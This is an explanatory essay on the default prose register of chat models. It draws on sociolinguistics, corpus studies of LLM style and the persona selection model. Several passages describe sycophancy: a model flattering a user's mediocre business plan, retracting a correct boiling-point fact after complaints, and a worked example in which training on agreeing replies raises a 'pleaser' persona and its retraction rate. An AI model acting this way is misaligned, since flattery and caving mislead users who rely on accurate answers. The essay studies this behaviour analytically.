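# The AI assistant's voice as a linguistic register, and what a consistent style says about values

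## Register, stance and politeness, and how a chat model gets its voice

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI systems that answer people in conversation. Different companies make them, yet their default prose is easy to recognise. It is polite, orderly and hedged, and it tends to end with an offer of more help. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies with its social setting, use the word *register* for a way of using language that goes with a situation or a role. Legal prose and the talk of a hotel receptionist are both registers. The *assistant register* is the way chat models write by default after training.

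The way people speak is a rough guide to their character. Someone who consistently speaks courteously and carefully gets a reputation as a courteous and careful person. It is unclear how far the same inference works for a chat model. Training a model to write in the assistant register might also give it attitudes, norms of politeness and standards of truthfulness, or it might give it only a writing style. A consistent voice across conversations may or may not be evidence that the model's priorities are consistent too. Linguistics supplies most of the vocabulary for asking these questions precisely.

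### Register, dialect and style

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, including the speakers' purposes. A description of a register has to cover the situation, the words and structures that are common in it, and the function that connects the two. The situation comes first, because people choose words and structures to suit it. Face-to-face conversation, for instance, has many uses of "I" and "you" and many questions, because two people are present and are talking about their own lives. A news report has few of these, because the reporter is addressing nobody in particular.

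Biber and Conrad also point out that very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. Conversation and news, for example, both use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. So a claim about the assistant register is about how often it uses certain features, and testing that claim requires a representative sample of assistant text and another register for comparison.

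A *dialect*, by contrast, belongs to a group of speakers, such as the people of a region or a social class. *Style*, in Biber and Conrad's sense, covers the habits of an author or period that reflect taste more than function. A Glaswegian barrister who favours semicolons has a dialect, a register and a style at once, and an observer can distinguish them by comparing the barrister's language in court and at the pub.

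That method works badly on a chat model because most of its text comes from roughly one situation, in which a stranger asks for something and the model answers. Habits that serve this situation, such as numbering steps, are mixed with habits that are probably just quirks, such as overusing one adjective. Style and register may not be sharply distinct anyway. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) cites the linguist Jack Grieve's argument that individual authors "write in subtly different registers", which would make much of personal style a small-scale form of register variation.

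An older scheme, from the linguist M. A. K. Halliday, describes the situation itself in terms of field, tenor and mode. *Field* is what is going on and what the talk is about. *Tenor* is who is taking part and how they relate to one another. *Mode* is the channel, such as speech or typed messages, and the part that language plays in the activity. A chat model's field can be anything from tax to poetry, but its tenor hardly changes, since a well-informed helper is serving a stranger. Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2022), in *Chatbots Language Design*, object that researchers have never agreed how to measure field, tenor and mode, and they prefer Biber's counting methods. The objection is fair, but "tenor" is still a useful name for what keeps the assistant register consistent across so many subjects.

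Chaves and colleagues also tested whether register matters to users. They took conversations between tourists and an information service and produced a parallel set with similar information but different rates of the linguistic features that mark a register. Participants then compared answers from the two sets for appropriateness, credibility and user experience. Register predicted their preferences better than who the participant was or who had written the answer. Credibility is the striking measure, because the answers being compared contained much the same information.

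### Stance, hedges and boosters

Register consists of habits across many texts, while *stance* is the attitude a speaker takes in a particular utterance, towards its content and towards the listener. The term is used loosely. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, counted 28 distinct usages in 19 studies. The linguist John Du Bois defined it more precisely in 2007 with the "stance triangle", whose corners are a speaker, another speaker and the object they are talking about. According to Du Bois and Kärkkäinen (2012), in *Taking a stance on emotion*, a speaker takes up a position by evaluating something, and in taking that position aligns to some degree with the other person.

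If a user calls a business plan brilliant and the model replies, "It's a solid plan," the reply evaluates the plan, positions the model as fit to judge business plans, and largely aligns with the user, though "solid" is slightly weaker praise than "brilliant". Du Bois and Kärkkäinen stress that alignment is a matter of degree, and that speakers adjust the gap between their stances and often deliberately keep it ambiguous. The stance triangle also helps describe *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. In a sycophantic reply, alignment with the user comes first and determines the evaluation, which reverses the usual order.

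Hedges and boosters mark *epistemic* stance, which is a speaker's stance towards the truth of a claim. In 1973 the linguist George Lakoff made "hedge" a technical term. Lakoff argued that category membership comes in degrees, and that expressions such as "sort of" and "strictly speaking" make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Ken Hyland, who studies academic writing and set out a model of how writers deal with readers in *Stance and engagement* (2005), uses the word more narrowly. For Hyland, a *hedge* ("might", "possibly", "it seems that") lowers the writer's *epistemic commitment*, or how far they vouch for a claim, and a *booster* ("clearly", "undoubtedly") raises it. Commitment also depends on whether the speaker keeps to the claim when somebody pushes back, which no choice of words can settle in advance.

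A hedge is weaker evidence of doubt when it comes from a chat model than when it comes from a person. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that models' expressions of uncertainty often fail to match the confidence that researchers can measure inside the model. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that the usual methods in research on hedging do not separate genuine hesitancy from performed hesitancy, such as an "I could be wrong" said only out of politeness.

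### Face, and what a threat to it weighs

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) set out to explain why speakers of unrelated languages are polite in such similar ways. Their explanation rests on *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the public self-image that everyone tries to maintain. Positive face is the desire for other people's approval, and negative face is the desire for freedom from imposition. Much ordinary speech threatens one or the other. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face and a request threatens the hearer's negative face, while a refusal, as *Keeping Up Appearances* (2020) notes, also protects the refuser's own freedom of action. Chat models regularly perform acts of this kind when they correct people, turn down requests and ask for clarification.

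How much politeness an act calls for depends, in Brown and Levinson's account, on a simple sum:

weight of the threat = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

D is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is a ranking of how much the act imposes in their culture. Speakers use more indirect wording as the sum of D, P and R increases.

In *Improvising Linguistic Style*, Walker, Cahn and Whittaker (1997) used the sum in a program that chooses wording for computer characters. Each term runs from 0 to 50. The program uses direct wording for a total of 50 or less, appeals to the hearer's wish for approval from 51 to 80, respects the hearer's autonomy from 81 to 120, and hints above that. Their test case is a character in the film *Casablanca* ordering drinks. A request for action has an R of 45, so if the waiter is an old friend (D = 4) with no power over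 the customer (P = 0), the total is 49 and the program produces "Bring us two cointreaux." With more distance or power it produces "You wouldn't want to bring us two cointreaux, would you?" The program leaves out Brown and Levinson's option of saying nothing when the threat is too great.

Walker and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and say that the real ones would have to be measured in each culture. They also concede that R should depend on what the speaker is saying as well as on the type of act. This seems right, because telling someone that their thesis fails is more serious than telling them that they have misspelt a name. Cultural differences matter for chat models too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that systems trained mostly on English data tend to fall back on Anglophone norms, which lean towards directness, so a chat model's default manner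 will not meet everyone's standards of courtesy.

### One correction in three registers

Suppose somebody writes that pasta takes longer to cook up a mountain because water boils at a higher temperature there. The pasta does take longer, but the water boils at a lower temperature, because the air pressure is lower. Contradicting a statement has an R of 35 in Walker and colleagues' scheme. The values of D and P in the table are invented, as is the wording.

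| Situation | D + P + R | Strategy | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One old friend texting another | 4 + 0 + 35 = 39 | Direct | "No, it's lower. Less air pressure. That's why the pasta's slow." |
| A helper on a cooking site answering a regular visitor | 20 + 15 + 35 = 70 | Approval | "You're right that pasta takes longer up there! The boiling point goes down with altitude, though, because the air pressure is lower." |
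| A junior employee writing to an important client | 40 + 35 + 35 = 110 | Autonomy | "You may well have checked this already, but I believe the boiling point might be somewhat lower at altitude, which could also account for the cooking time." |

The friend and the helper state the physics with equal certainty. The friend's "No" also asserts that the other person is wrong. The helper adds that the visitor was right about the pasta, which is true. If the helper had opened with "What a brilliant observation!", the physics would have been just as accurate, but the helper would also have committed to praise that had little basis.

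The junior employee commits to very little. "I believe", "might", "somewhat" and "could" leave room to back out without contradiction, and the client can't learn from the sentence that there was a mistake. The hedging is honest if the employee is unsure, but if the employee knows the physics and is only being careful with a client, it understates what the employee knows, and the client can't tell which is true.

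A speaker can be polite about an error in at least two ways. One is to add something for the listener's benefit without changing the claim, which is less truthful only if the addition is false. Another is to weaken the claim, which changes what the speaker is committed to. Silence, Brown and Levinson's last resort, leaves the client's mistake about the physics uncorrected. Whether a change of register also changes truthfulness depends a good deal on which of these devices the register uses, and the assistant register uses both compliments and qualifications.

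### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A chat model learns its manner during training instead of having it written in by hand. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how. In *pretraining*, a developer produces a *base model* by training a large neural network to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents, including books, news articles, code and conversations on web forums. In one of the paper's examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the base model continues the story with his dilemma and the lukewarm reference he ends up giving. To do this, the model needs more than grammar. It has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call such characters *personas*.

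A base model has no particular voice of its own and can continue text in any register that is common enough in its training data. Developers first got an assistant out of a base model by prompting it. They put the user's question into a document set out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, and the model continued the document from the start of the assistant's turn. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the question. These examples made a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the network itself. Since fourteen examples were enough to produce the assistant's manner, some version of it must already have been available in the base model.

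Developers now go further, with *post-training*. They give the model many conversations and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine what the network computes) to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. Part of post-training is *fine-tuning*, further training on a chosen set of examples.

A good reply in the training data is usually correct, courteous and well laid out. When training reinforces the whole reply, it reinforces manner and substance together, with no label to show which earned the reward. A model could therefore come out of post-training with both, or with more of the manner than the substance, which makes it harder to know what its voice reveals.

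Marks and colleagues distinguish "the Assistant", the character whose lines the model writes, from an "AI assistant", the whole working system. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or values to the network itself but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader can discuss what the envious colleague in the story wants.

### Three things called values

Even with the Assistant as the owner, "values" can mean three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

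Researchers find out which values a model *states* by asking it. The answer is itself text in the assistant register, and post-training may have shaped it directly. Bhattacharya and colleagues distinguish a person's stance, which is a public statement of an evaluation, from their attitude, which is a private evaluation. The two are related but not the same. This distinction is also useful for models, since a statement like "I care about honesty" is a stance.

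"Values" can also mean the priorities that a model's *choices* show. To study these, researchers need cases in which two aims conflict. For example, a user might wrongly insist, at first politely and then crossly, that water boils at a higher temperature up a mountain, so the model cannot both please the user and be accurate. The model's responses across many such cases show which aim it puts first. This sense of "values" matters most to people who rely on a model, and it is the most useful meaning for the word when it is used without qualification.

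Finally, researchers can study what a model's internal states represent. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues cite 2024 work by Adly Templeton and colleagues, who found patterns that were strongly active on passages where people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When Templeton's team added one of these patterns to the model's activations, the Assistant began to behave in the corresponding way. This is good evidence that the pattern can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence of how the model tends to behave without that change, since a model needs some representation of flattery to follow a novel with a flatterer in it.

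A model's stated values, internal representations and behavior can be inconsistent with each other. A model might generate text that puts honesty first, contain a good representation of honesty, and still retract a correct boiling point after a user complains twice, all in the same pleasant voice.

Researchers and theorists have offered three views of how such a voice relates to values. The first is that the voice brings a character with it, because ways of speaking point to kinds of speaker, which sociolinguists call *indexicality*, and because training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would have given it, according to the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues describe. The second is that voice and values are separable, so a developer could change either without changing the other, just as the barrister talks differently in the pub but keeps the same principles.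 The third is that the voice follows the listener, as human speech does in Allan Bell's theory of *audience design*, so a model may sound consistent only because it has been talking to similar people.

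## What corpus studies measure in the assistant's prose

All three views assume that chat models have a recognisable voice. Readers' impressions are weak evidence of this. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked them to pick the human one. The participants began with mistaken ideas about what AI prose is like, and those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Counting linguistic features is more reliable, and linguists had a method for it long before chat models existed.

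### Scoring a text on Biber's dimensions

Douglas Biber set out the method, *multidimensional analysis*, in a 1988 book. A program counts 67 features, including contractions, past-tense verbs and prepositions, in every text of a large and varied collection. A single count is hard to interpret, since a text with few contractions could be a tenancy agreement or a hymn. Biber therefore used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds features whose rates rise and fall together across texts.

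One group of features that occur together contains contractions, "I" and "you", questions, present-tense verbs and hedges. Texts with many of these have few nouns, prepositions, long words and attributive adjectives (those placed before a noun), and vice versa. The two groups are opposite ends of a single dimension, which Biber labelled "involved versus informational production". Biber and Egbert (2024) explain in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* that the label is an interpretation, which assumes that features occur together because they serve related purposes. Another of the six dimensions Biber found in English separates narrative from non-narrative text.

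CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* describes how to score a text on a dimension. The analyst keeps only the features strongly associated with the dimension (by convention, those with a "loading" of at least 0.35 in either direction). The analyst then converts each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the collection's average. Without this step, nouns would dominate the score, because a text can have hundreds of nouns per thousand words and only a handful of contractions. Finally, the analyst adds the z-scores of the features with positive loadings and subtracts those of the features with negative loadings.

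Suppose a chat model explains why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The table scores its answer on a simplified version of the involved–informational dimension, with four features and made-up numbers. Rates are per thousand words.

| Feature | Sign | Rate in the answer | Average | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | + | 5 | 15 | 10 | −1.0 |
| "I" and "you" | + | 30 | 40 | 20 | −0.5 |
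| Nouns | − | 240 | 180 | 40 | +1.5 |
| Attributive adjectives | − | 80 | 60 | 20 | +1.0 |

score = (−1.0 − 0.5) − (1.5 + 1.0) = −4.0

A friend's messages on the same subject might have rates of 35, 80, 140 and 40. The z-scores would then be 2, 2, −1 and −1, which give a score of 6.0. In Biber's data, with the full set of features, face-to-face conversation averages about 35, general fiction about 0 and academic prose about −15.

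Conversation scores high partly because people have no time to edit while they talk, so they contract words and leave things vague. That explanation doesn't apply to a chat model, which produces a text message and a legal memo by the same process, one piece of a word at a time. The score still describes the model's text well enough.

### What post-training does to a model's prose

A good way to compare a model with people is to have it continue something a person wrote. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, describe two collections made this way. They took 500 samples of recent British English and 676 samples of Czech, covering many genres, gave the first 500 words of each to a model, and kept the rest for comparison. The English collection runs to about 27 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the Czech one to 21.5 million. Base models continued the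 text. Chat models tended to summarise the passage or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue "in the same manner and style".

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the same three linguists scored 16 models on Biber's six English dimensions and on eight dimensions for Czech. They needed a yardstick, because human texts also change as they go along. The second parts of the English originals were on average 1.5 points closer to the informational end than the first parts. So for each dimension they calculated

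shift = average gap between human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the gap between the two human parts

and then combined the shifts into one overall distance, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

Most models shifted English texts in the same directions. Their continuations were more informational than the human ones and referred to things explicitly where people rely on words like "here" and "later". They differed little from the human texts in narrative style. The shifts in Czech were much larger. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall distance of nearly 40, and the worst models in English scored only slightly higher.

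Meta's Llama 3.1 base model produced the most human-like English. Its continuations differed from the originals about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well. Milička and colleagues compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, because its training data contains no text from other language models. Post-training is a likelier reason that later models sound alike than training on such text, though both could contribute. Llama's base model may well have trained on text from other models too, and its English was still the closest to human writing.

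In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues used the same split-text design on 8,290 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and compared Biber's features individually. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development", "robustness"), at 2.1 times the human rate. The Llama 3 base models stayed close to human rates on most features, while the post-trained versions differed from human writing in much the same direction as GPT-4o. Larger models were no more human-like than smaller ones.

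Vocabulary changed too. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, at 155 times the human rate. The word is normal in a novel, but GPT-4o used words like it across all sorts of genres.

It is unclear what in post-training causes the change, because developers don't publish the details. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and the post-trained Llama models may differ from each other because the people who rated their answers had different preferences, or because the models practised different tasks, such as summarising. Either influence might also explain the style that the models share, though the study doesn't test this. Knowing which one does would help in relating voice to values, because a style that raters reward could come with other things they like, such as agreement, whereas a style learned by practising summarising need not.

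### Writing without a sample to copy

Both research teams asked models to match the style of a given passage, so their numbers measure the habits that remain when models try to write in another style. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) object in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that 500 words of fiction already show a model what fiction looks like, so asking it to continue them mostly tests copying. They instead described a situation (who is talking, about what, and in which medium) and left seven open models to work out the appropriate language. The situations covered spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news.

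Their measure treats each text as a point in a space with 67 dimensions, one for each of Biber's features, and compares the cloud of human texts with the cloud of model texts:

distance² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

The result is close to zero if the two clouds have the same shape and position. Two samples of 600 human texts from the same register rarely differ by more than about 0.0025. Every model's texts differed from human texts by more than that in every register, even with up to three human examples in the prompt. Spoken conversation was especially hard to match, and every model's version was less involved than real speech. Alibaba's Qwen models came closest to human texts in conversation, stories and news, and the Swiss model Apertus came closest in research papers and how-to articles.

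Models also varied less than people in four of the five registers, all except conversation. In an earlier study, *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 50 student essays and the openings of 50 Wikipedia entries, and in November 2023 had ChatGPT-3.5 write on the same topics. Within each group, ChatGPT's texts differed from one another about as much as the human texts did, even though many different people had written the human ones. But its essays and encyclopaedia entries were more like each other than the human ones were. On the main dimension of function-word use (words like "the" and "not"), the human essays and entries were clearly distinct, while ChatGPT's were statistically indistinguishable when the prompt asked it to pretend to be a college student. With a plainer prompt, ChatGPT's essays and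 entries differed somewhat, but less than the human ones did.

ChatGPT also used unusually many nouns and adjectives. Its 50 most frequent words included 18 content words, among them "ethical" and "challenges", compared with two in the human texts. Dentella and colleagues suspect that the model marks tense, aspect and mood less often because language models can't assess what makes a statement true. The Llama base models count against this explanation. Their grammar is much closer to human grammar than that of the chat models made from them, but there is no reason to think they are better at assessing truth.

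### A register, a personal style, or both

Chat models' prose shows signs of both a register, which is tied to a situation, and a personal style, which is tied to a speaker. It also has some habits that don't fit either description well.

Nearly all the models share some features. GPT-4o, Llama, Gemma (from Google) and Apertus all overuse participial clauses and nominalisations, and so does Qwen except in stories. The pattern appears in models from five developers, so the quirks of a single model can't explain it.

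Milička and colleagues provide better evidence for a register. They ran GPT-3.5 under two sets of instructions, the short request to continue the text and the long system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before the conversation) that told the model it was ChatGPT. The style shifted a long way, and fairly evenly across genres. Under the ChatGPT prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than it did under the short request. The request to continue the text came in a different place in the two set-ups, which might account for some of the shift. Still, the language changed with the role while the network stayed the same, as expected of a register.

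Models differ in the finer details. GPT-4o uses more downtoners ("barely", "nearly") than people do, and Llama 3 uses fewer. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish between text by humans and text by each of six models, using only grammatical features. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and it mostly erred by confusing a large and a small version of the same model. Nieth and colleagues likewise found that models from the same family resemble each other, and *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models fell into distinct clusters.

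Milička and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that there is no single "AI language" and that each chatbot has its own *idiolect*, the linguists' word for one person's way of using language. They coin "aidiolect" for the AI version. Their own results point somewhat more to tendencies that most models share, and models from one company often did not group together. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because they grouped models by their averages on a few broad dimensions, where individual habits cancel out, while the studies that found families of models compared dozens of separate features. They also compared successive products from the same company, which may have had quite different post-training, instead of two sizes of one model.

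Chat models keep much of the assistant's grammar when they continue a thriller or write casual conversation, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that they write formally even in neutral contexts. A barrister drops the courtroom manner at the pub, but habits that a whole group of speakers keeps in every setting are more like a dialect than a register.

The assistant register is probably a real register that models acquire in training for one job and then also use outside that job, with each model family having its own variety. However, most of the models in these studies are a year or more old, and favourite words in particular may change with each release. The studies also rely on isolated prompts, so they can't show whether a model's style converges on a user's over a long conversation.

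### Hedges, boosters and talking to the reader

Most counts show chat models hedging less than people do, despite their reputation for hedging. Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, found significantly fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers in ChatGPT's argumentative essays than in essays by British students. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models tried to influence quiz-takers' answers, and the people used hedging terms about 40% more often. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) cites work from 2023 with similar findings. However, *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* found that hedges and boosters were common in both human and ChatGPT texts, presumably because research articles are expected to include them.

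ChatGPT also addresses its reader less often than students do, at least in essays. In *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, Jiang and Hyland (2024) compared 145 student essays with 145 by ChatGPT. They counted features that address the reader, such as questions, personal asides and an inclusive "we", and checked each case by hand. The students averaged 16.99 per thousand words and ChatGPT 5.40. Questions and asides were especially scarce in ChatGPT's essays.

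These results don't transfer easily to ordinary chat. Jiang and Hyland's example prompt asks for 16 persuasive essays at once, which gives the model little reason to be chatty or tentative. A chat reply addresses an actual user and often ends by offering more help. Chat models' reputation for hedging probably comes from such replies, especially on medical or disputed questions, and essays and quiz advice are a poor sample of them. Hedging therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of chat models' prose, whereas heavy noun use does.

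Models change the stance of other people's writing as well. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model had half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. Even when asked for minimal edits, models reduced pronouns by 31% to 56%. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) measured how four models changed essays by people writing in a second language. The originals had 7.97 hedges and 9.26 boosters per thousand words. One model roughly halved both, but GPT-4o left hedges almost unchanged at 7.88, and DeepSeek v3 raised them to 8.68 while slightly reducing boosters.

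The spread in hedging between essays shrank sharply under all four models, including GPT-4o, whose average stayed close to that of the originals. If the average holds steady while the spread narrows, then on the whole the tentative writers have lost hedges and the confident ones have gained them. The revised essays are therefore a worse guide to how sure each writer was, which the average doesn't show.

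A cruder problem is that word lists ignore context. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, counts hedges with a fixed list of 57 words, under the rule, given in its appendix, that "membership is the whole test". A hedge inside a quotation counts as the author's own. The list includes "around", so GPT-4o's sentence about Bryan dancing around the ring would count as containing a hedge. Jiang and Hyland's manual checks avoid such mistakes, but the largest studies don't attempt them because they are slow.

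Even a perfect count of hedges can't show whether the model has any doubt or would give way if a user objected. A model that uses "might" only in its wrong answers can have the same rate per thousand words as a model that uses it at random. Researchers also have to check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, and then push back on both to see whether the model gives way.

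## The view that a voice brings a character with it

Some researchers think that training a model to write courteous, orderly and eager replies also gives it much of the character of someone who would write that way. Support for this view comes partly from sociolinguistics, which studies how wording becomes associated with kinds of people, and partly from a theory of training in which a model's predictions about a speaker change with what the speaker says.

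### How wording comes to suggest a kind of person

The linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs argued in the early 1990s that indexicality usually works in two steps, an argument Mary Bucholtz sets out in a chapter of *Stance* (Jaffe, 2009). A linguistic form *directly* indexes a stance, such as tentativeness, and *indirectly* indexes the sort of person who supposedly takes that stance. If people think of women as tentative, tentative wording starts to sound feminine. Eventually listeners skip the middle step and hear the wording as feminine in itself, even though, in Ochs's words, "few features of language directly and exclusively index gender".

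Bucholtz illustrates this with Scott Kiesling's research on "dude" among American fraternity members. The word directly indexes what Kiesling calls "cool solidarity", friendliness without too much enthusiasm. That stance is particularly useful to young men, so "dude" sounds like a young man's word, although other people say it too. In one recording, a student playing Monopoly demands a property from his friend, then adds "Dude" to soften the demand.

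The same two steps apply to a chat model's "Great question!", which directly indexes approval of the user and indirectly suggests someone whose job is to make customers feel welcome, such as a shop assistant or tour guide.

One phrase rarely establishes a character, because a style consists of many features that occur together. Du Bois's term *stance accretion* describes how stances that a person takes repeatedly also build up into an identity. For example, someone who softens every criticism for years comes to be seen as a tactful person, by themselves as well as by others.

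Asif Agha, another linguistic anthropologist, studied how the public comes to associate a whole way of speaking with a type of speaker, a process he called *enregisterment*. It happens largely through people commenting on how others speak. Agha's best-known example is Received Pronunciation, the British accent that elocution guides, novels and newspapers helped turn into a nationally recognised sign of education and status. The assistant register is probably going through something similar, since people now parody it and complain about it online. These parodies and complaints can end up in the training data of later models, and Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots already appears to influence the characters current ones adopt.

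These associations vary between listeners and over time, so a voice that clearly suggests one character to one audience can suggest a different character to another. At the California high school where Bucholtz recorded Mexican immigrant teenagers, a teacher and her aide warned that *güey* was a vulgar insult, but the boys used it about once every ten seconds, mostly to address their friends. A study of Lakota, a Native American language, in a collection edited by Abbou and Baider, compares how people in two periods talked about words that mark the speaker's gender. It finds that in the more recent talk, the words had lost some of their indirect meanings and gained others.

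### People who took on a new register

Indexicality concerns what listeners infer. A stronger claim is that a way of speaking changes the speaker. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) is the best-known account of this. Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984, and afterwards spent a year among the strategists. At first their vocabulary appalled her. They called civilian deaths "collateral damage" and a bomb with less radioactive fallout a "clean bomb".

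Cohn learned the strategists' terms and found them fun to say. The more she used them, the less nuclear war frightened her, and she could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She then tried to discuss strategy in plain English, but the strategists treated her as ignorant, so she went back to their terms. Their language made some thoughts hard to express. Saying "peace" marked a speaker as a soft-headed activist, and the nearest acceptable phrase, "strategic stability", referred to a balance of weapons. She would get excited about a new military argument against using nuclear weapons first, and realise a day or two later that she had forgotten the moral one. She concluded that learning the language was "a transformative, rather than an additive, process".

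Colleen Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, describes a similar change in herself, even though Cohn's article had warned her about it. She read the article as a student in 2016 and later became a scholar of nuclear strategy. She now catches herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the jargon, and she has more sympathy for the policymakers who use it.

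Both accounts are self-reports, and the language was only part of what changed around the two women. Cohn's workshop came with luxurious rooms, a large fee and lunches with prominent political figures. She came to think that milder or blunter words would make little difference by themselves, because the strategists' theories were about weapons. In one text she quotes, an attacker who has used up more missiles "ends up worse off" than the country it has just bombed. She also suspected that the language was largely "a gloss" on decisions officials had made for other reasons.

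Cohn still opposed American nuclear policy at the end of the year, and the hawks and doves around her used the same vocabulary with the same pleasure. The register changed what she felt and noticed much more than which side she was on. That effect is still serious, because people can't act on a priority they have stopped thinking about.

Elizabeth Mertz, an anthropologist and law professor, studied a larger group for *The Language of Law School* (2007), using recordings of first-year contract law classes at eight American law schools. The professors' questions steered students towards precedent and the authority of courts, and away from whether an outcome was fair. The recordings are good evidence of what students learned to say in class, but not of how far their own sense of fairness changed.

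Experiments can separate the effect of speaking from the effect of its surroundings. In 1978 E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked participants to read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be read kindly or unkindly. In a later version of the material, a man called Michael rarely changes his mind even when he should, which could make him persistent or stubborn. Participants then described the man to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him, and they matched their descriptions to the listener's attitude. When they later tried to recall the original essay, their memories were biased in the same direction, even if the researchers first asked two weeks afterwards. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) reports that knowing the listener's attitude was not enough to produce this bias, which disappeared when participants expected to write a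 description but never did.

Higgins and Rholes called this "saying is believing", and thought that the label a speaker chose, such as "stubborn", distorted the memory. *Shared Reality*, a 2021 review by Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, reports that the speaker's reason for choosing the label matters a great deal, which it shouldn't if the label alone distorts the memory. In a 2008 experiment, some participants got the usual instructions, some got money for matching the listener's attitude, and some had to exaggerate for their own amusement. The table gives the difference in average tone between participants whose listener liked the man and those whose listener disliked him.

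| Reason for matching the listener | Difference in descriptions | Difference in later recall |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 2.10 | 0.93 |
| Money | 4.20 | −0.01 |
| Amusement | 8.40 | 0.02 |

The participants who slanted their descriptions most had no bias in their memories. German students who described someone to a Turkish student also adjusted what they said, but their memories did not become biased. In another experiment, Echterhoff and colleagues had participants write their descriptions, then told them whether the listener had identified the man. Their memories were biased only when the listener had succeeded. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) had participants describe one person to two listeners with opposite opinions. The participants adapted their descriptions to both listeners, but their memories shifted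 only towards the opinion of the listener with whom they had formed a shared view.

People do sometimes come to believe what they say, but mainly when they trust the listener and are trying to work out the truth together. A receptionist who is paid to be cheerful may not feel any more cheerful. This is a problem for arguing directly from human speakers to chat models, since the assistant's manner looks more like the receptionist's than like a conversation between friends. A better argument would need to explain how training affects a model.

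### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues predict that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would have given it. A base model has learned from its training data which habits of speech and behavior go together in people, so changing one habit can change others too.

In its strictest form, the theory treats fine-tuning as conditioning on evidence, which is what Bayes' rule describes:

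P(character | prompt, reply) = P(reply | character, prompt) × P(character) ÷ P(reply | prompt)

P(character) is a character's weight in the model before training on the example. The denominator is the reply's average probability over all the characters, using these weights.

Take the user from earlier who calls their own business plan brilliant, and suppose that the plan is mediocre. With made-up numbers, let the model give a weight of 0.9 to a careful character and 0.1 to a pleaser. The careful character would agree that the plan is brilliant with probability 0.2, and the pleaser with probability 0.8. After training on one reply that agrees, the pleaser's weight is

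(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31

A second such reply would raise it to 0.64 and a third to 0.88, if each counted as independent evidence.

This could affect replies on unrelated subjects. Suppose the pleaser would retract a correct claim about boiling points 70% of the time when a user complains, and the careful character 10% of the time. Before training, the model would retract it 16% of the time (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1). Training on one reply that praises the business plan would raise this to about 28%, and training on three would raise it to about 63%, even though none of those replies is about boiling points.

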